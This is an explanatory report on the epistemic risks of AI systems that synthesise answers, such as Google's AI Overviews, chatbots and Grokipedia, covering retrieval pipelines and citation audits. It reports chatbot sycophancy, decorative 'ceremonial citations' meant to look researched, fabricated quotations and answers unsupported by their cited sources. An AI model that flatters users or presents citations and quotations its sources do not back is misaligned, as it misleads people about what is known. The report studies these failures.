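# Epistemic Risks of AI Systems That Synthesise Knowledge for Their Users

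## How AI systems turn many sources into one answer

A synthesis system is an AI system that draws on many sources and returns one integrated answer in its own words. The most familiar examples are Google's AI Overviews, which appear above many of its search results, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT when they search the web before replying. People used to type a question into a search engine, open a few of the pages it listed and decide which to believe. A synthesis system does most of that work in seconds. Researchers have begun to ask how this affects people's beliefs and shared knowledge. They call the possible harms epistemic risks, where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge, belief and the reasons for belief.

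### Text, one piece at a time

Every such system is built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next. Software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". Developers set the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. They then tune it further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. The parameters store whatever the model can reproduce about the world from training alone, which Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call parametric knowledge in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. Nobody can look through this knowledge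 as they could a list of facts. The model produces false sentences by the same calculation as true ones, and they read just as fluently.

Synthesis systems partly solve this problem by fetching documents and giving them to the model before it writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The probabilities then depend on the fetched text as well as on the training, so an answer about yesterday's election can be right even if the training ended months ago. But the fetched text only shifts the probabilities and doesn't guarantee that every sentence is based on it. Where the documents lack information, the model can fill the gap with what it learned in training, without any sign to the reader that it has done so.

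### One question, start to finish

Suppose someone asks an AI system how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Companies handle such questions differently and publish few details, but the general pattern is well understood.

Before writing an answer, a search engine has to decide whether to produce one at all. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports Google's position that an overview appears only where its systems determine that a summary adds something to ordinary search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that Google does not publish the criteria or thresholds. A user who gets no overview cannot tell whether Google held one back.

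Next the system rewrites the question. Google's version, called query fan-out, runs several related searches across subtopics and pools the results. For the question about rice, that might mean one search on storage times, another on bacteria that survive boiling and another on reheating. The choice of searches fixes how the question is interpreted. The user may only have wanted to know when rice goes hard and dull, but these searches will lead to an answer about food poisoning.

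Each search runs against an index, a stored record of the pages that a crawler has collected. Older indexes match words, while newer ones also convert the query and each page into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search fetches the pages closest to the query, and ranking then reduces the number of results. A page may be missing for reasons unrelated to the user's question. Its publisher may block crawlers, or may have used the switch introduced in mid-2026 that keeps a site out of Google's AI features. The user doesn't get a list of the pages that were left out.

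Whole pages are long and text costs money to process, so the system typically splits pages into passages, scores each one against the query and keeps the highest-scoring ones. This tends to remove context. If a food agency's page gives "four days" in one paragraph and "provided you cooled it within an hour" in the next, the system can keep the first without the second.

The model then writes an answer from the sources that remain. Suppose these include official pages from two countries, one giving one day and the other four. The model can give the cautious figure, the generous one or a range, or it can explain that the agencies disagree and why. Any of these choices is defensible, but the user sees only one, often with no sign that there was a choice. Instructions that the developer wrote in advance, which users seldom see, also affect how long the answer is and how sure it sounds.

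AI systems either have the model insert a citation as it writes each sentence or match finished sentences to passages afterwards. Both methods need some standard for how closely a source must match a sentence. A page about storing rice may be cited for a sentence about reheating it because the two share most of their vocabulary, and the link looks the same as one to a page that supports the sentence. Whether a cited page supports the particular claim attached to it (its claim support) is also separate from whether the claim is true.

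Google then displays the overview above the ordinary results and folds longer overviews behind a "Show more" button, so the caveat about cooling, if the overview still includes it, may be hidden. In a dozen countries, Google also runs advertisements inside overviews, and Rijo notes that Google matches them to the text of the overview as well as to the query.

A deep research agent runs this loop many times. Given a larger question, such as whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump, it drafts a plan, searches, processes the results, and uses what it found or failed to find to choose the next searches. After minutes or hours, it writes a cited report. All the hidden choices recur on each pass, and their effects compound. If the first round frames the question as one of running costs, later rounds will mostly look further into running costs. A report that cites dozens of pages may still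 depend on a choice the software made in the first minute. Repeating the loop also adds a new choice, which is when to stop.

### From ranked links to written reports

For its first decade and a half, Google answered a query with a ranked list of links, and the user chose which to read. Featured snippets, introduced in 2014, put a single passage from one page in a box above the links. This passage could serve as an answer, and the user could still see which page it came from.

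In May 2023 Google unveiled Search Generative Experience, an opt-in experiment that synthesised answers to search queries. It renamed the feature AI Overviews and launched it to US users in May 2024. Within days an overview had suggested using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, an idea that came from a joke in an old forum post. According to Rijo, Liz Reid, then head of Search, blamed such errors on misread queries, missed nuance and "data voids" (subjects on which little good material exists), rather than on the model making things up. Her explanation is consistent with the pipeline, since retrieval and selection let the joke through and the drafting step repeated it. Reid also said that content-policy violations occurred on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, but that rate does not measure how often overviews were wrong.

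Chatbots reached the same point by adding search. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with no access to the web, and OpenAI gave it a search function in late 2024. Google released a deep research agent in December 2024, and OpenAI released one in February 2025. Google then added AI Mode, a conversational form of search that writes long answers and takes follow-up questions. PPC Land (2026) reported that in May 2026 Google redesigned its search box for the first time in more than 25 years and introduced agents that keep working in the background. By July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, was describing AI Overviews and AI Mode as one "seamless" experience. Search engines and chatbots now differ little, since both search the web and write answers.

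### How many people, and how often

Four of these services reportedly have more than one billion users each. Google said at its May 2026 developer conference that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, as reported in Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026), and Pichai said in July that AI Mode had more than one billion. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, passed one billion monthly users in the autumn, up from 650 million a year earlier. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to an OpenAI figure reported by Bloomberg and in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These numbers should not be added together, because many people use several of the services and some counts are weekly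 while others are monthly.

The usage figures also count different kinds of use. The 2.5 billion users of AI Overviews include anyone who saw one even once during a search. AI Mode has a billion users, but it handled only 6.8% of the searches in the October dataset of Similarweb, a web-traffic firm, as Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's search-like queries now come to about a fifth of Google's volume, counting each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, as Southern (2026) explains in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*. The company has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so the figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

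Published estimates of how often AI Overviews appear vary widely. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing records of US adults and found AI Overviews on 18% of Google searches in March 2025. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in January and February 2026 found them on about 42% of participants' own searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got overviews on 13.7%.

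The gap between the first two figures is probably due in part to timing, because Google was extending the feature throughout that year. The third figure is low mostly because of the queries the researchers used. They were trending queries, many of which are names in the news. Sports queries made up 51% of the sample, and 9.8% of them produced an overview. Two-word queries made up about 41%, and 3.4% of them produced one. Only 4,198 queries, less than 8% of the sample, opened with a question word. Of those, 64.7% produced an overview, rising to 84.3% for questions beginning with "how". The rate for queries that didn't open with a question word was 9.5%.

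At those rates, a sample in which three queries in ten were questions would show an overview about 26% of the time. Phrasing alone would produce a rate of 42% only if nearly six in ten queries were questions, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rate also varies with query length and subject. Overviews appeared for 58% of queries of six words or more, 26.6% of health queries and 7.5% of politics queries. The crawler also used a fresh browser with no history, from a single location in Virginia, which is not how people usually search at home. For epistemic risk, the rate for questions matters most, because a person who types two words to reach a football club's website is not looking for an answer.

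### What people get from it, and what could go wrong

According to Rijo, Google built AI Overviews because it concluded that some questions have no single page that answers them well. Comparing mortgage terms, for example, can mean reading several pages. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google and so have an interest in the claim, argue that conversational systems now rival search engines for tasks that need comprehension and synthesis, and that they could make specialised knowledge available to people who have had little access to it. They also note that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone already relies on others, from scientists to journalists, for knowledge. A system that can explain an oncology guideline in plain words at any hour, and then answer follow-up questions, meets that need.

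User behaviour supports some of this. According to Google figures cited in Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones, which suggests that people are asking for things they would once have split into several searches or not asked at all. The reach of AI Overviews is weaker evidence of demand, because they appear whether or not users want them, and Xu and colleagues note that Agarwal and Sen found no gain in user satisfaction from them. ChatGPT's user numbers are better evidence, because people have to choose to open it.

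*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the worry. It defines epistemic risks as dangers to people's shared ability to "form accurate beliefs, reason well, and maintain a healthy information environment". This definition emphasises the collective. A hundred million people getting the same wrong idea about rice from the same source is a different sort of problem from one person's small, private mistake. But the shared ability is made up of individual ones, so an epistemic risk can begin with a single reader who stops checking.

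Yang and colleagues single out three mechanisms. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which includes deliberate political or commercial misuse and unintended harms such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In a synthesis system, this can enter at the drafting step, where wording and emphasis are settled out of the user's view. The second is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a machine and risks weakening people's ability to do that work themselves. A synthesis system takes over the work of finding and comparing sources. The third is feedback loops, in which people absorb what AI systems write and publish more like it, the systems draw on that in turn, and the range of ideas available to both narrows. Yang and colleagues hold that such loops are already making what people think and write more alike, and that they may eventually split people into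 separate camps as well. They expect the three mechanisms to reinforce one another. They also think that AI could improve people's reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

Plain error is not one of the three. A summary can misreport its sources without persuading anyone of anything in particular and without any loop to amplify the mistake. This is the most ordinary way for a synthesis system to go wrong, and it can happen at every step between the question about rice and the answer.

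## What separates a synthesis system from a search engine, an encyclopedia and an ordinary assistant

Leaflets, web pages and encyclopedias can all give the wrong storage time for rice. A synthesis system differs from them in how much of the reader's work it does, and that work has five parts.

### What the reader no longer does

*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022), an early critique of plans to answer searches with language models, describes a tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. Given a list of links, the tenant decides which to open, whereas a synthesis system selects the sources itself. *Re-orienting search engine research in information science* (2024) points out that search engines have a very low quality threshold for the pages they index, which leaves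 the sorting to ranking software and readers.

The pages may also disagree, as the official pages on rice did. Suppose a charity advises tenants to keep paying what rent they can, while a company advises them to stop paying and hire it. A tenant who reads both pages can ask who profits from each piece of advice, but a synthesis system weighs the advice without showing the tenant how.

When a synthesis system merges its sources into one voice, readers also lose the differences in look and tone that help them tell a government page from a charity leaflet or a sales pitch. Elise Silva, an information researcher interviewed in Hendrix (2024), *AI and Epistemic Risk*, uses the term "container collapse" for what happened when books, news reports and blogs all became web pages and grew harder to tell apart. Silva sees synthesised answers as the next step, leaving readers with even less context.

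A search engine's links suggest where to look, but a synthesis system's direct answer also implies that the user doesn't need to look further. In 2021 Google responded to the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender argue that a good system would have challenged the question, because answering it accepts that some language is the ugliest. A reader browsing links might have noticed that assumption.

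Finally, a synthesis system does all this on demand, for any question. No encyclopedia has an article on whether a particular tenant who paid late in March and has a lodger can stay until June. The system now applies the general rules to the user's own case. People used to do this themselves, and found out along the way where the rules were unclear.

An AI system acts as a synthesis system when it selects among sources, weighs them where they conflict, combines them into a single account and presents the result as what is known. Nearly all the important systems also answer any question on demand, which lets one product replace a great many reference works, but the definition doesn't require this.

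### Older forms of reference

| Form | Selects | Weighs | Merges | Presents as known | On demand | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | Partly, by ranking | No | No | No | Yes | Every page listed |
| Featured snippet | Yes, one page | No | No | Yes | For some questions | The page quoted |
| Wikipedia article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sources, past edits, editors' arguments |
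| Human literature review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Authors, search method, sources |
| Assistant editing a letter or writing code | No | No | No | No | Yes | The original letter, or whether the code runs |
| Synthesis system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Citations, if it gives any |

Synthesis is not new, since Wikipedia and literature reviews already do it. They differ from AI systems mainly in the rules they follow and the records they leave. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes Wikipedia's "no original research" policy, which bars editors from adding unpublished analysis or synthesis. An editor may not, for example, combine two sources to reach a conclusion found in neither. A synthesis system routinely draws such conclusions, and the tenant with the lodger is asking it for one.

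Wikipedia also keeps its disputes in public. Anyone can read an article's earlier versions, see which changes other editors reversed and follow the argument on its talk page. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) points out that this process leaves uncertainty and disagreement visible. A literature review gets a similar result. Its authors sign it, and in a systematic review they state which databases they searched, with what terms, and why they excluded some studies, so others can repeat the search. But a review can take months and covers one question.

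A synthesis system differs from earlier tools because its software composes the claims and picks the sources for them. Automation alone does not set it apart. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that bots made about 16% of the edits to English Wikipedia by 2009, mostly for narrow chores such as reversing vandalism.

### One chatbot, two kinds of use

The same chatbot can be an ordinary assistant for one request and a synthesis system for the next. When a user asks it to shorten a cover letter, it works on text the user supplied, and the user can compare the two versions. When the user asks whether employers still read cover letters, it has to draw on many sources and give a single account of what they show. Similarly, in programming, when code fails to run, the user can see that something is wrong, but a request for the best-supported library for some task is a question about the world, even if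 the answer is a line of code.

It therefore makes more sense to classify uses than products. Marchal and colleagues take a similar approach with their broader category of "epistemic AI agents", which also covers systems that run experiments. They define these by what the systems do and how they affect the surrounding stock of knowledge, and leave aside whether software can hold justified beliefs. (Whether it can be an authority is a further question.)

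### Hard cases

A chatbot that answers from memory, with its search function off, still counts as a synthesis system. Its developer selected the sources when assembling the training text, and training blended them before anyone asked a question. For example, Wikipedia supplied 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to Mehdizadeh and colleagues. Such a weighting applies to every subject at once and involves no judgement about a particular one, such as tenancy law. The reader can check less here than in any other case because there is no list of pages to open.

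A summary of a single lease doesn't count as synthesis. The software chooses which clauses to mention and may get them wrong, but the tenant knows whose document it is and can check it. If the tenant then asks whether the terms are normal, the software has to draw on other sources, and its answer does count as synthesis.

A report that lays out three positions on rent control without choosing between them still counts as synthesis, because saying that experts fall into three camps is a claim about the state of knowledge. The software chose how many camps to present and how much space to give each, so the reader decides only which position to accept. When Google researchers proposed offering a range of answers to controversial queries, Shah and Bender raised the related objection that a list of viewpoints does little to help people judge if it doesn't show how widely each one is supported,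 or by what kind of source. Such a list can also put a fringe idea level with a well-supported one.

Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, has every feature of a synthesis system except answers on demand. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. It had roughly 885,000 articles at launch and more than six million by August 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). The company's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations.

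Many of Grokipedia's early articles involved little synthesis by Grok, because Wikipedia's volunteers had already selected and weighed the material. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the articles it collected derived from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying, and that the articles carrying that licence were on average 90% similar to the originals. Where Grok rewrites, the sources change. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily revised articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type. Academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and about 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to user-generated material, such as tweets and forum comments, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. Many pairs of articles still cited a similar mix of sources, but the pairs on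 the Holocaust and George Washington were among those that differed most.

These categories describe the type of source, not its quality, and the result depends on the counting method. *What did Elon change?* had found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did. That study looked at an earlier version of the site. Its method probably matters too, because sorting sources by website misses scholarly books cited without a link.

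Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can submit suggestions through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects them. In the early months, the median wait for a decision was about three minutes. By January 2026 Grok was making more of the changes than people were. The site publishes a log of suggestions for each article, but DiResta and Robertson found it unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, the log changed many suggestions from accepted to rejected, in several cases even though the article still contained the change. On about 24 April, the encyclopedia stopped updating without announcement. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to mention that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Updates didn't resume until late September.

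Grokipedia does not answer questions itself, but AI systems cite it in their answers. DiResta and Robertson report that Ahrefs, a search-analytics firm, counted about 356,000 of these citations, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million.

### Search, evaluation and synthesis in one step

In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI is becoming part of how people think and should be designed as such. They describe the move from search engines to chatbots as "epistemic centralization". A search engine's ranked list showed several sources, which encouraged people to compare them. A chatbot gives one response, so finding, evaluating and combining sources become a single step for the user. Earlier tools took over particular functions, such as memory or calculation, but a chatbot also takes over judgment. Users may feel well informed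 because an explanation is always available, while losing the means to check it.

It is a position paper and does not measure how much comparing people used to do. The paper acknowledges that nobody has directly validated its framework and that it treats "AI" as more or less one category. The second limitation matters here because an answer with working links gives the user more to check than one from memory.

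Shah and Bender had made a more detailed case four years earlier, starting from what people do when they search. Some searches are lookups, such as for the height of Mount Fuji, and a direct answer suits many of these. Others are closer to learning. Someone buying a mattress may not know what one should cost or which features matter, and finds out by browsing. Someone in the US who wants the number of a 24-hour advice nurse may not realise that the right number depends on their insurer or hospital. They have at least a chance of noticing this from a page of results that names several insurers and hospitals, but a single phone number gives them no hint of it.

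Part of this argument is out of date. Shah and Bender expected a language model to generate a plausible number, and thought it would take "science-fiction level advances" to match a human specialist, who would ask about insurance. Chatbots now search the web and can ask about insurance, but they don't always do so, and users can't request a distinction they have never heard of. Shah and Bender wanted search tools that put sources first and let people move between browsing, learning and looking things up. It is still reasonable to want this from a chatbot.

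A good reply to both papers is that they compare chatbots with a kind of searching that may never have been common. Ranking already steered readers. Mckay, Saling and colleagues (2022), in *Where Do Queries Come From?*, point out that different wordings of the same need produce different results, so people were seeing different parts of the web without knowing it. Smith and Rieh (2019), in *Knowledge-Context in Search Systems*, observed that results pages also mixed links with facts stripped of their context. Shah and Bender themselves concede that search results were biased, and that a page full of stereotypes can leave the impression that everyone thinks that way. For someone who clicked the top link and compared no other sources, an answer drawn from six pages could well be an improvement.

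Lists of links didn't make most people careful, but something is still lost when a synthesis system replaces them. A list leaves the alternatives on screen for the few who will look, such as a suspicious patient or a journalist, and those few catch mistakes that everyone else would have missed.

### Old risks and new ones

According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, identified four risks of answer engines in November 2025: lost context and attribution, trust inflated by a conversational style, sycophancy, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into giving harmful information). Answer engines worsen the old problems of lost context and misplaced trust, both of which a search engine's featured snippet could cause. They also worsen two other old problems, misinformation and filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. The ODI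 cites research suggesting that on social media these bubbles may result more from users' choices than from algorithms. Sycophancy adds a new risk, because a chatbot can write a new argument for whatever its user already believes, while a search engine could only rank agreeable pages higher.

Chatbot answers are also private, so if one contains a mistake, nobody but the user may ever see it. A mistake in a Wikipedia article is visible to everyone who opens it, and any of them can fix it.

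Merging sources can also produce claims that appear in none of them. The journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes an example in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). In one Grokipedia biography, Adair spent 19 years in minor-league baseball, managed the Chicago White Sox for a time and then won a Pulitzer Prize. The baseball career belonged to another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. The biography borrowed heavily from Wikipedia's separate articles on the two men and was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". A list of links would have shown the two articles separately.

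## Whether the answer says what its sources say

The error in Grokipedia's biography of Bill Adair was in neither of its source articles, so checking an AI answer takes more than checking its sources. People tend to use "accuracy" to cover whether a claim is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether that page is a good source, but an answer can do well on any two of these and fail on the third.

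### Truth, support and source quality

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC of chatbots' answers to news questions, has many examples. Asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. The claim matched a reputable source, but the news was almost 20 years old. Perplexity, an answer engine, wrote that people who arrive at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can meet with hostility. It had taken this from a newspaper column without indicating that the column was satire.

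Support can also fail on its own. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked Google whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

Anyone who can read a cited page can check whether it supports the answer, but checking whether the answer is true takes expertise or a reliable answer key. Most audits of AI answers therefore measure support, not how often the answers are false.

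### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines the standard measures, citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. A statement with no citation counts as unsupported, even if it is obvious. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

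Suppose a system answers the question about cooked rice with eight claims and ten citations.

| Claim | Pages cited for it | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, which contains the claim | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Two, which both contain it | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | Two, with half of it each | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | One that contains it and one on another subject | Yes | 1 of 2 |
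| 5 | One, which contains it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 6 | One, which doesn't mention it | No | 0 of 1 |
| 7 | One, which contains half of it | No | 0 of 1 |
| 8 | None | No | None given |

Five of the eight claims have full support, so citation recall is 5/8, or 62.5%. Seven of the ten citations count, so citation precision is 7/10, or 70%. Either measure is easy to game when used alone. A system could raise its recall by attaching fifty links to every sentence, which would sharply lower its precision. It could also get perfect precision by citing a source for one easily supported sentence and none for the rest.

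In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had 34 people score four answer engines on 1,450 queries each. Average citation precision was 74.5%. Average recall was 51.5%, and ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. The engines with the least precise citations also got the highest ratings for usefulness. With only four engines, that pattern could be chance, but Liu and colleagues plausibly explain it by noting that Bing Chat, which had the best precision, often copied its sources closely even when they were irrelevant to the question. For example, it answered a question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society with well-cited passages about biological evolution.

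Those products are long out of date, though later audits still use versions of the same measures.

### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues also checked the content of the overviews in their audit. Their 55,393 trending searches, run over 40 days in 19 subject categories, had produced 7,583 overviews. They expanded each one and downloaded the pages it cited. They then used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

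Those pages directly supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0% counted as unsupported. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims, the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%, and no cited page mentioned the other 7.0%.

Xu and colleagues label this largest group "omitted", meaning that the overview includes information missing from its sources. One overview listed AXS, a ticketing site, as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, while its cited pages named only other sellers. Such a claim may well be true, since the model could have learned it in training, or Google could have supplied it from a source that the overview didn't list. Contradictions are more clearly mistakes. Another overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but cited a page that described the spacecraft looping around the Moon without entering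 orbit.

A claim that is missing from the sources is also harder for a reader to catch than one they contradict. A reader can see a contradiction by opening the right page, but has to read every source to establish that none of them contains the claim, and the median overview cited eight.

The audit's method probably raised the 11.0% figure in some ways and lowered it in another. The audit didn't download pages from social media and video sites, so it may have marked some claims as unsupported when a YouTube video or Reddit thread did support them. If that were true of every contradicted or omitted claim in an overview that cited such a site, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The audit also misjudged live information. Weather pages had changed by the time the crawler read them, so correct temperatures looked invented. But the audit compared each claim with all the cited pages, so it missed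 cases where the overview attached a claim to the wrong page. The software's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

### Good sources don't guarantee supported claims

Google describes its overviews as backed by top web results, but 29.8% of the domains they cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, and only a quarter appeared in the top five. Users who scroll past an overview to the results will therefore often not find the publishers it draws on.

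The sources that overviews cited were rated higher on average than the first-page results, at 0.732 against 0.611 on a scale from 0 to 1 built from expert and crowd ratings of news sites. This is partly because social media and other user-generated pages made up 41% of the first-page results but 14% of the overviews' citations. The advantage disappeared when Xu and colleagues instead used a rating based on how news sites link to one another.

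Agnoli and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction for health questions. Compared with the top five ordinary results, overviews drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on government and academic sites, and their sources scored slightly lower on four of six credibility criteria. The two findings are compatible because a whole first page includes a lot of social media, while the top five results for a medical question, with videos excluded, are much more credible.

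Xu and colleagues also found that source quality and claim support were largely independent. This makes sense, because a model can add claims from its training even when it has an excellent source. Better sources would therefore improve the supported claims without removing the unsupported ones.

Whether sources support an answer may also be a poor guide to whether it is true. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and had a language model grade the AI overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The grades had almost no relationship with the share of statements that the cited sources supported (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match). Overviews without any citations did about as well as the rest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing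 content, which checking an overview's claims against its sources can't reveal. Still, the result gives patients no reason to treat citations as a sign that the advice is right.

One person also can't rely on another's earlier check. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same pages, and even fewer had the same wording.

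### More correct answers with less support

Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. It used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of hard factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%.

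The company's own account differs slightly. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) presents 37% and 56% as shares of all answers, right or wrong, to the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. The equivalent shares of correct answers alone are about 42% and 60%. Support fell by either measure, but the evidence for the fall comes from 158 questions, not 4,326. The evidence that support was low in February is stronger because Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews in that round. Of these, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

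Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions because they apply to different parts of an answer. Oumi marked an overview correct if it got the requested fact right, but fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the overview gives the right year, the architect's name and the length of the main span. If the linked passages don't include the length, the answer is correct but not fully supported. A newer model that retains more from its training could get more years right and also add more details that its sources lack.

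Nobody outside Google can tell whether this is what happened. Webb suggests that models trained to reason at length may hallucinate more. Agnoli and colleagues raise another possibility, that the system writes the answer first and then looks for pages that match it. In that case the links would be little evidence of where the answer came from, and a system that got better at writing answers could still be poor at matching pages to them.

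Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". According to Webb, a spokesperson argued that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has corrected answers and about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, which in any case doesn't affect the support figures, since Oumi measured support against the linked pages. The complaint about unrealistic questions stands, because few people ask Google questions as obscure as SimpleQA's, and both accuracy and support may be better on ordinary ones.

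The newspaper's most alarming number has the same problem. In the passage quoted by beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, the *Times* multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation applies an error rate from deliberately hard questions to every search, including the many that show no overview.

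Oumi's method also made claims less likely to count as supported. It compared them only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text from the same pages, or sources that Google didn't list. Oumi sells this kind of checking, so it benefits from finding a need for it.

### What journalists found in news answers

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared news questions, plus some of their own, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They collected more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. DW reports that journalists, who did not know which assistant had written each answer, rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinion.

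Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, but also answers with no sources, invented links and links to irrelevant pages. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of these "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. For example, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. It used only three of them, and the others included a report on a mumps outbreak.

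Some mistakes would have been obvious. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. To find other mistakes, readers would have had to check the source. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's words and presented the result as a direct quotation. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

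Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The test may also have raised the figure, because each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often credited the broadcaster in its text without linking to any of its pages, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that the instruction may have prompted this. Ordinary users rarely give such an instruction. But the assistants had better access than usual, since many broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI systems off their sites, according to Search Engine Journal.

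The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, because they compete with these assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between products fairer, but it couldn't correct for journalists who were strict with all of them.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones. No later round seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures when it called for stronger rules on AI companies in July 2026. The companies have since replaced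 the models that the study tested, so its percentages are no longer a guide to current products.

### Two answers on the same page

Researchers can also find errors without an answer key by looking for answers that conflict. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, using 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the searches. On 22% of results pages, an overview appeared together with a featured snippet, the older box that quotes a single web page. The researchers compared the two by hand and found them inconsistent in 33% of these cases.

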